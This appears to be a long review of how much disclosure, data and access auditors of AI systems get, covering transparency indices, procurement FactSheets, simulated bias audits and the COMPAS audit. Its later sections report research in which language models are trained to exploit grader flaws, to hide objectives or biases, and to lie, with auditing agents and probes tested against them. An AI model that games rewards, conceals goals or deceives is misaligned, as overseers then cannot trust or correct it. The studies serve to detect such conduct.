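The index's average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, and much of the fall came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. Only nine of the fourteen companies in the 2024 edition returned in 2025. The published scores imply that those nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Losing the other five therefore lowered the average by about 3 points, and lower scores among the nine lowered it by about 6. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, accounts for the remaining 8 or so.

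Mistral accounts for about 4 of the 6 points lost by the returning companies. Its score dropped from 55 to 18 after its flagship changed from a downloadable model to one that Mistral keeps on its own servers. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, compared with 25 for the others. The gap exists partly because companies often reveal unpublished information in these reports and partly because secretive companies are less likely to write them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to report dropped from 74% to 30%.

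The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost one or two points on average, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

The questions also changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it has to publish the code and the prompts (the inputs given to the model). Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, a company now needs to name only its five largest sources of a given kind of data. It is unclear how much of the 6-point fall among returning companies came from harder questions.

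Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing a particular fact. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a named type, but for its next flagship model it gave only the chip type and total hours, not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. These are clear losses, but there are too few of them to measure a trend across the industry.

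Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing questions by asking the same ones about every model. They applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 entries from 17 families of downloadable models. All 24 concern pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Each entry was one release, or several versions that the developer had documented together.

The average entry met about 9 of the 24 requirements. Islam and Zaman then compared each release with the one before it in the same family. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Across six DeepSeek releases, the score fell from 6 to 3.

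The method may account for some of those declines. If a developer left an unchanged procedure out of its new report and did not refer readers to the old one, the new release lost the point. Older models had also had more time to accumulate documentation. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, then one researcher checked every score and the second checked them again using the first's records. Their results support the view that disclosure has declined, but by less than the index's 17 points.

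They also found that an unchanged total can hide losses. Two successive releases of OLMo, a family of unusually open models, both scored 17. The newer one gained three points, including one for the subject areas its training data covered, but lost three others, including those for the amount of computing power used in the final training run and for the other models it depended on. An auditor who saw only the totals might assume that the older answers still applied.

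### Indicators that an auditor could use

Most of the 100 indicators would be of little help in an audit of a hiring or lending tool. The index gives a point for an organisation chart, for example, and another for the amount of water used in training. The indicators that bear most directly on an audit concern test results and the means of checking them:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
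|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Access to the training data for an outside party | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safeguards | 0 |

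Nearly every company publishes results, but hardly any include what an outsider would need to repeat them. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reports of its risks may lead to lawsuits.

Overlap between training and test data matters because a model that saw the test questions during training may be remembering the answers. If a vendor chose its underlying model for a high reading-comprehension score, an auditor would want to know whether the test was in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, reports that only IBM describes its training data in enough detail for researchers to rebuild them. IBM is also the only company that lets outsiders see its training data, but even it did not earn the point for overlap.

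All 13 companies keep a public log of changes, but at least six don't disclose how they number and retire versions. A vendor that builds on one of those six may not be able to tell which version scored a given applicant. No indicator specifically covers selection rates or error rates for different groups of people in a particular use, and the developer of a general-purpose model would rarely have those figures.

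Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that outsiders could combine the amount of computing power with other details to reverse-engineer its methods. These reasons are weaker grounds for withholding information from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement than from the public or rivals.

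### FactSheets for local government

US cities and counties buy most of their AI systems from private vendors, and their staff often lack the expertise to question what vendors tell them. In 2023, state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. No law requires vendors to fill it in, but in practice they must do so to join the coalition. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a public, searchable registry. Coalition staff check the sheets mainly for completeness and leave each government to judge their accuracy.

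Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. The products included chatbots for residents, tools for reviewing permit applications and software for detecting urban blight, so only some help make consequential decisions. Two researchers scored the answers on a scale published by the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure.

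Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 sheets scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3. One vendor whose sheet scored 1 on training data wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images". In a typical answer that scored 2, a vendor of permit-review software said it had trained its product on old project files from municipal permitting departments. It did not name the municipalities, so a small rural county could not tell whether the files resembled its own.

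The answers about performance were no better. Vendors reported no results on 21 of the 39 sheets, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance, such as accuracy. Vendors who gave figures often didn't explain how they had obtained them. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but an auditor could not repeat that test without knowing which questions the vendor had asked and what counted as a correct answer. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset. Some gave business benefits instead of performance results, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report.

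### Why vendors hold back

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Vendors worried most about competitors, and they assumed that anything they wrote to a government agency could become public under freedom of information laws. One said they would leave out their company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious.

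Other vendors did not have the information because they had built their products on another company's general-purpose model. The FactSheet is designed for people who can see the whole system. Several people suggested adding a list of common underlying models so vendors could tick the one they used.

Many vendors also saw the FactSheet as advertising, partly because the public registry works as a marketplace and a completed sheet may be the first thing a customer sees about the product. Some buyers encouraged this. One city finance specialist wanted to know how a product solved the problem and did not care how it worked. Others, including an official who worried about harm to women and people of color, wanted details of the training data. The pressure to disclose in Grossman's and Milgrom's models disappears when buyers don't penalize vendors for leaving out test results.

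The interviews therefore give some support to both main explanations for silence in the economic models. Fear of competitors fits Verrecchia's model, in which publishing can harm a company, and dependence on a supplier fits Dye's, in which a company may have nothing to report. But the interviews can't show how many of the 21 vendors without published results had run tests and disliked the outcome, because a vendor in that position would be unlikely to tell a researcher.

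### FactSheets as the start of a conversation

Vendors and officials both told Kuehnert and colleagues that the FactSheet helped start a working relationship in which better information could follow, and the researchers do not regard it as a failure. One official recalled a vendor who gave imperfect answers but felt safe enough to try, because the agency had made clear that it was not setting a trap. A vague answer can also prompt a good question. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through a mandatory human review. An agency could then ask who did the reviewing and how often they overruled the system. A later auditor could ask for the records of those reviews and, if there were none, report that as a finding.

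The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. Most of it is participants' accounts of their own dealings, and the researchers did not compare purchases made with and without a FactSheet. They recruited participants partly through personal contacts in the coalition, whose leaders were partners in the study. Those vendors and officials had already chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so they were probably more open than most. Vendors outside the coalition may well disclose less, which makes the gaps in the 39 sheets more striking.

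Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They advise governments to use FactSheets alongside independent audits, trial runs and their own tests.

### The Hiroshima reports

Vendors' answers to open-ended questions are hard to compare because each vendor chooses what to emphasise. The G7's voluntary reporting scheme, which grew out of its Hiroshima AI Process, uses a more structured template. The scheme opened to the public in February 2025, and 20 organisations in seven countries submitted reports in that first year, according to the OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*.

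The template covers how an organisation identifies risks, tests its systems, reduces the risks it finds, monitors systems in use and handles incidents. It also covers who is accountable and how the organisation marks or traces AI-generated content. An organisation could probably describe all of these practices in full without giving any test results. The reports are more useful as a record of what a company claimed to do. If a developer wrote in 2025 that it tested every release for bias, an auditor in 2027 could ask for the test reports for each one.

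The OECD article compares the reports to the standard risk disclosures of large financial institutions, but banks make many of those disclosures under a legal duty, and supervisors can check them. The article is mainly about what the scheme could become, and the number of participants does not show how good their reports are. One of its proposals would help with audits of decision tools by extending the scheme from model developers to the companies that build applications on the models and those that deploy them. For the résumé tool, that would bring in the vendor and the client, who hold most of the evidence.

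### The limits of counting

A score depends heavily on who wrote the questions. The researchers behind *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation requirements in the EU's AI Act. The average was 64% of the available points. Several of the same models appear in Islam and Zaman's study, with very different results:

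| Model | Score on 24 pretraining questions | Score on 21 questions from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 63% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 | 21% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 | 17% | 74% |

The AI Act questions cover more than pretraining, the subject on which companies disclose least. The two sets of questions produce partly similar results. Apertus ranks first on both lists, but Gemma's documentation rates well on only one. A score of 74% alone doesn't show whether the missing 26% includes information an auditor needs.

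In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company can earn a point without disclosing the requested information if it states that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it. An auditor would then know whom to ask but would still not have the answer.

A zero also does not always mean that the information is unavailable to an auditor. Islam and Zaman gave no points for the mix of languages in the training data to any of the 14 most open models, because none of the developers had described it fully enough. An auditor who obtained the training data could count the languages directly. The index team also found that published information is easy to miss. They had an AI agent search for documents from the six companies that had not written reports, and it found relevant material that the human researchers had overlooked on 8 to 17 indicators per company. The agent also missed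 things, and people had to check which of its finds were relevant.

None of these researchers checked companies' statements against internal records. Suppose one résumé-screening vendor falsely claims to have tested its system on 5,000 applicants and found 93% accuracy for both men and women, while another admits that it has run no tests. The first would score higher on the scale that Kuehnert and colleagues used, but an auditor would learn more from the second, which truthfully disclosed a gap that somebody can fill.

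Scores also describe documents as they stood on the day someone read them. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late, as Stanford HAI notes, leaving readers without one for some time after the release. British lawmakers questioned the delay, but the index score does not record it. Documents can also change after the count. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) studied the safety frameworks in which 12 leading developers say how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. An auditor might well use these promises as criteria, and would then need to know which version applied.

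Zhu compared successive versions and checked whether each developer's own account of the revision mentioned the changes. For 64% of the changes that mattered, a reader of that account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. The figure drops to 30% if any mention of the topic counts as announcing the change. Developers left out 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

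In nine cases, a developer had replaced a file with a different text under the same web address or version label. Two people who downloaded what appeared to be the same framework a few months apart could therefore have copies containing different promises. Zhu has published a fingerprint of every version collected. Fourteen of the files survived only in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, and Zhu could not recover three versions known to have existed.

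## Experiments that vary what the auditor is given

Counts of published documents show what an outsider can read, but not how wrong an auditor would be with only that material. In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so nobody can check the auditor's work against it. Some researchers have therefore built systems whose bias or hidden behaviour they already knew, given auditors different amounts of material, and compared the auditors' answers with the truth.

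### When group totals are enough

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated bias audits of two models. One predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, so that an agency could direct help to people without it. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the available records and kept the rest for the audit, about 7,750 people in the recidivism case and 66,500 in the insurance case. They repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the records.

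The auditor had to compare how the model treated two racial groups, which is one of the simplest tasks in the field. For recidivism, the main measure was the difference between the shares of Black and white people flagged as likely to reoffend. For insurance, it was the average gap between the groups in two rates: how often the model correctly predicted that someone had coverage, and how often it wrongly predicted this. Both models had small gaps, so Zaccour and colleagues also made versions with large gaps by changing the group labels attached to the predictions.

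The simulated auditor received totals for each group, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without the predictions. In the last case, the auditor also knew the model's type and settings and used the records to train a copy.

The totals came as a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many people in a group the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, cleared correctly and cleared wrongly. Auditors can calculate group parity metrics from these counts. For example, they can calculate the résumé tool's impact ratio of 0.67 from four numbers (60 of 200 men and 36 of 180 women), without the applicants' names, scores or résumés. If the totals are reported honestly, an auditor will therefore get exactly the same figure from them as from the full file.

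A company may hesitate to release even totals, because the figures for a small group can reveal something about one person. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each count before release. A setting called epsilon (ε) controls the size of the noise, and lower values protect people better but distort the totals more. In the version Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise changes each count by 1/ε on average, which is about two people when ε is 0.5 and about twenty when it is 0.05.

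Suppose the résumé tool's client used an ε of 0.5, and the noise moved two men from "selected" to "rejected" and two women the other way. The published figures would be 58 of 200 and 38 of 180, and the ratio would be 0.73 instead of 0.67, still below four-fifths. With an ε of 0.05, a shift of twenty people could make the tool appear to favour women. The same shift would barely change the ratio if each group had several thousand people. Zaccour and colleagues found that an ε of 0.05 gave reliable results with samples of more than 5,000 people, while a sample of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5.

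They consider noisy totals well suited to public release and would like organisations to publish them by default. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied only on totals to examine an algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. Its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

However, whoever publishes the totals chooses the groups and may leave out combinations such as women over 40. Totals also do not show which part of a résumé produced the gap. The auditor needs individual records to answer questions like these.

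### How small samples mislead

Individual records are useful only if there are enough of them. Zaccour and colleagues gave the auditor between 1% and 100% of the audit records. The typical estimate stayed close to the truth at every sample size, but estimates varied widely in samples of fewer than 1,000 people. In one recidivism case, the true gap was −0.07, a disadvantage of seven percentage points for Black people. With more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, an auditor would have reported that the model slightly disadvantaged white people instead.

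This happens because each group's rate varies by chance from sample to sample. If a model flags a share p of people, and the sample contains a people from one group and b from the other, the typical error in the gap (its standard error) is roughly:

√( p(1 − p) × (1/a + 1/b) )

The recidivism model flagged about 70% of people, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 575 Black and 425 white people. The formula then gives an error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a sample of 500. The auditor needs four times as many people to halve the error.

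With errors of that size, a true gap of seven points should appear reversed in only about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. Zaccour and colleagues reported much higher rates, which may be because they drew further random samples from each sample and pooled results across the 100 splits. Both steps add variation that an auditor with one sample and one fixed model would not face. Their percentages are good evidence that small samples can reverse a finding, but they probably overstate how often this would happen in a single audit.

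The size of the smaller group matters more than the total. If only 50 of the 1,000 people came from one group, the typical error would be almost 7 points, and about one sample in seven would show a difference in the wrong direction. Zaccour and colleagues advise having at least several hundred people in each group, and more if the data are incomplete. An auditor studying older Black women, for example, may not find that many in one employer's records.

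Small gaps are also harder to detect than large ones. The résumé tool's client had 380 applicants. If the tool tended to select men three percentage points more often than women, it would still appear to favour women in about one in four batches of that size. Zaccour and colleagues found such reversals highly unlikely when a model was strongly biased, although small samples could still make the bias look much larger or smaller than it was.

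An auditor who lacks the predictions needs still more records, because most of them go into training the copy. Zaccour and colleagues used 70% for training. With the same number of records left for the audit itself, the copy gave results as reliable as the original. But in the recidivism case, the auditor would have needed about 20,000 records instead of 7,750 to bring 90% of its estimates within the full audit's range. The method also depends on accurate information about the model's type and settings. A developer could publish that information without giving access to the model, so disclosure can partly replace access here.

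### Incomplete and artificial records

Companies often remove information before they give records to an outsider, sometimes for sound privacy reasons. Zaccour and colleagues damaged the records in several ways and checked how many of the auditor's estimates still fell within the range from the full audit. These are averages over both datasets, large and small gaps, and three parity metrics, for an auditor who could obtain the model's predictions:

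| Change to the auditor's records | Estimates still within the original range |
|---|---|
| 70% of people removed | 68% |
| 97% of people removed | 22% |
| 1 of 18 features missing | 60% |
| 6 of 18 features missing | 26% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| 5% of key values missing for that group | 37% |
| 20% of key values missing for that group | 6% |
| Synthetic records in place of real ones | 4–9% |

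An estimate outside the range may still identify the right group and give roughly the right size, so it is not necessarily misleading. Zaccour and colleagues thought a wrong conclusion was highly unlikely when the sample was large and the records were complete.

A feature is a fact that a model uses, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Missing features cause problems when the auditor has to run the model on the records. If the file already contains the model's predictions, deleting a column doesn't change them. Removing weak features usually didn't change the auditor's conclusion, but removing one important feature could mislead the auditor. When the true gap was large, missing features made it look smaller.

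An auditor can count the people and blank cells in a dataset, but may not notice that a whole column is missing unless they know which features the model uses. Zaccour and colleagues say that auditors often don't know this. A model card could list the features. The auditor still wouldn't have the missing column, but would know to ask for it.

Missing values distorted the audit most when they were more common in one group. The researchers deleted values of the five most important features, but only from the disadvantaged group's records. This made a model that treated the groups about equally look more biased than it was, while for a strongly biased model it made the gap look smaller. Applicants with irregular careers may well leave more blanks on a form, so the résumé tool's auditor should check whether women's records are less complete than men's.

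Synthetic data gave the worst results. These are artificial records generated by a program that has learned the statistical patterns in real ones, so companies can share them without disclosing anyone's real records. Zaccour and colleagues used four such programs to produce 100 datasets each. When the real data showed a gap between groups, the synthetic data understated it. With data from one program, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the true gap was small or large. For the models with large gaps, none of the estimates fell within the original range. A company could therefore share synthetic data in good faith and still hide its model's bias. Zaccour and colleagues note that the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have both presented synthetic data as a useful audit tool.

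The simulated auditors had several advantages over real ones. They knew everyone's race and what had happened to each person, and they faced only one kind of damage to the records at a time. They also dealt with only two groups and yes-or-no predictions. Zaccour and colleagues expect that records with several problems at once would often be useless.

### Trading access for queries

Companies resist opening their models to auditors more than they resist answering queries. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) investigates whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

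Goyal and colleagues used a probe in place of a human auditor. A probe is a small neural network that learns an audit task from examples with known answers. They measured data by the number of queries or recorded replies available to the probe, and computing power by the probe's size. Access began with the model's final output. For the simplest models, this was a yes-or-no prediction, and the next step was the raw score behind it. A neural network calculates in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers to the next. The researchers then gave the probe access to the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the score, one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

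Their first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For medium-sized and large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

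A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor who could send thousands of realistic queries could measure it without a probe. If the résumé tool's vendor refused access to the model's internals but allowed unlimited queries, the auditor would lose little on this question.

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when more of one can replace some of the other without making the audit worse. They suggest that companies and auditors could bargain on this basis, and that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together. How much of one resource is needed to replace another depends on what the auditor wants to find out, and for some questions no substitution is possible.

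### Checking whether the answers are true

The simulated fairness audits all assumed that the company supplied honest figures. But a company that deleted 30 rejected women from its log could publish an impact ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.67, and a reader who repeated the calculation would also get 0.80.

In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response to the auditor's query with its response to a different input. The researchers tested how well the probe could distinguish these falsified responses from honest ones, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

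When the probe received only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Each answer was plausible on its own. Detecting a false one would have required knowing what the model really does with that input, which is what the auditor was trying to find out.

Giving the probe more access to the model raised its AUROC. Adding the raw score raised it by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about the input and so can show that a response belongs to a different query. More data also helped, up to about 100 queries per model, once the probe had access to more than the prediction.

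These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so access did not make detection easy, although the average includes probes with very little data. The probe was also trained on many labelled examples of honest and falsified responses, which a real auditor would rarely have, especially for a new kind of falsification.

Goyal and colleagues tested single responses, but published totals raise the same difficulty, because an auditor cannot tell from a plausible number how someone produced it. Publishing totals can be enough to settle a question about parity if the totals are true. To check them, an auditor needs some form of access to the system or the records behind them.

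That access does not always have to include the model's internals. An auditor could run a copy of the model, so that the developer cannot alter its answers, or compare the client's totals with records from another source. If the system gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor could also send a query twice, once openly and once as an ordinary customer, and compare the answers. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from the committed model without revealing the model. Goyal and colleagues did not compare their probes with these methods.

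The models in both tasks were also tiny. Each had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, and the researchers trained them on randomly generated data. The explanation for the fairness result should hold for larger models because it depends only on the definition of a fairness gap, but the size of the gains from each hidden layer may change.

### Detecting lies

An auditor may want to know whether the reasons a language model gives for its answers are honest. In their third task, Goyal and colleagues used the probe to classify whether replies from language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were lies. The probe was trained on examples in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about that statement.

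Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer given to the probe, the one nearest the output. It added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For three of the four models, a company that gave the auditor access to only that layer would have provided nearly everything useful for this task. The probe for the fourth model, Mistral, kept improving as it was given deeper layers.

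More data partly made up for missing access. A probe without access to any hidden layers reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. A probe with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with 3,000. The access an auditor needs also varied between models. AUROC from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model could allow too little access to another.

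The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of the new tests, models denied knowing an answer, or chose a different answer from their usual one, when the user had stated a harmful purpose. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse.

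Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie. A tool that misstates its reasons for rejecting an applicant might do so without being instructed to, and the auditor could then learn little from a high score on the familiar test.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Some audits, unlike fairness audits, start without anyone knowing what the problem is or whether there is one. Marks and colleagues tested this kind of audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic graders that developers use to train chatbots. The model learned to give answers that these graders wrongly reward and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

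Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams could examine the model's parameters and training data. Goyal and colleagues report that the team that failed had only API access, a form of black-box access.

The result fits the view that black-box access is not enough for an open-ended search, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. That team might have done worse for other reasons, such as less skill or a bad early guess. The experiment also can't show whether access to the parameters or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. This matters for disclosure because a developer could let an auditor read the training data without giving access to the parameters.

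In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a new version of the test model and its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They built it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, and report that it also withstands black-box attempts to expose its objective. This confirms that other researchers can build such a model and that it is hard to audit from outside. They did not repeat the contest between teams, so the comparison between levels of access still relies on the original four teams.

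Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes an agent with tools for chatting with Marks and colleagues' model, analysing data and examining the model's internals. The agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fix on an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, so an audit's success evidently depends partly on how well the auditor uses its access to the model's internals.

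The largest comparison is *AuditBench*. Its 56 language models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, the agent guessed correctly at least once in 35.5% of runs.

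The agent did best with black-box tools. Its highest success rate, 58.0% of runs, came when a second AI model generated many varied openings of text and the model under audit continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals improved results on some models but worsened them on others. One tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered model often produced confessions to faults it did not have.

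This appears to contradict Marks and colleagues' result, but the experiments gave the auditor different things. No tool in *AuditBench* gave the auditor access to the training data. Its best black-box tools required more access than an ordinary chat window provides, so a developer would have to arrange that access specially. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

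The training method also affected the results. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with most of the added tools than with chat alone.

### Hidden bias in medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran a similar test that is closer to consequential decisions. They trained versions of a language model on medical exam questions, giving each version one of three biases. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some preferred aggressive treatment for young patients, and some preferred low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then examined 163 versions and tried to identify the bias in each.

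The auditor began with ten answers from cases in which the bias could appear. It then questioned the model and could use three tools to request information about the model's internals. It found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. All three tools helped with racial bias, but one made the auditor's results worse on age bias.

Questioning alone worked best when the model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its written reasoning. If a model reached a biased answer without mentioning the characteristic, the auditor had much less evidence. A hospital that kept its model's final recommendations but not its written reasoning would therefore deprive a later auditor of useful evidence.

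Wang and colleagues warn that training a hidden behaviour into a model can damage its other abilities, and that this can change how well an audit tool appears to work. They compared two versions of a model that chose low doses for an Asian patient. An internal tool surfaced words about the patient's race in both versions, but words about minimal treatment only in the version with better general medical accuracy. Among the models with gender bias, however, the same tool surfaced less from those that were better at conversation. Nobody yet knows which of these artificial models best resembles a commercial system whose bias arose by accident.

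## Audits carried out without the developer's agreement

An auditor who works without the developer's agreement has to get material from sources other than the developer, usually public records, an organisation that already runs the system, or files that a government agency releases on request. Detailed accounts of what the auditors had and lacked are available for three such audits, which examined the COMPAS score used in US courts, a warning system for hospitals, and a Dutch city's model for detecting welfare fraud.

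### COMPAS and a county's public records

By 2016, Northpointe (now equivant), the company that sold COMPAS, had written a guide for practitioners and had reported a test of its own score in 2009, but it had not disclosed the calculations behind the score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters audited the tool anyway. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS heavily and Florida has strong open-records laws. A records request to the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people with pretrial scores, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

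The reporters had to find out who had reoffended, which the simulated auditors of recidivism models already knew. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

ProPublica also had to decide what counted as reoffending and which scores counted as a prediction of it, and used Northpointe's guide for both decisions. Northpointe described the score as predicting "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years", so ProPublica counted new arrests over two years. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to the guide, supervision agencies were more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones, so ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

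The reporters had at least two years of information on 7,214 people. These were the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Did not reoffend, but scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| **False positive rate** | **44.85%** | **23.45%** |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Reoffended, but scored low | 532 | 461 |
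| **False negative rate** | **27.99%** | **47.72%** |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

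Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The reporters also found that the score correctly ranked two people by risk 62.3% of the time for Black defendants and 62.5% of the time for white defendants.

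Both sides could be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

In each of two hypothetical groups of 100 people, the score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend. The score flags 30 of them, along with 20 people who will not, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In the second group, 40 people will reoffend. The score flags 24 of them and 16 others, so the false positive rate is 16 out of 60, or 27%. The score is equally predictive in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first.

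The same steps give a general formula. Let p be the base rate, t the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and so:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × t × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. Using the base rates in ProPublica's data and the average t and v for all defendants, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone could therefore produce most of the gap ProPublica found. The real gap was wider mainly because the score flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

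Full access to the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute, because judges and defendants have reason to care about different measures. A judge uses a score to estimate how likely the person is to reoffend, so equal predictive value matters to the judge. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% is due to policing. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who raised a similar possibility in 2013 about another risk score.

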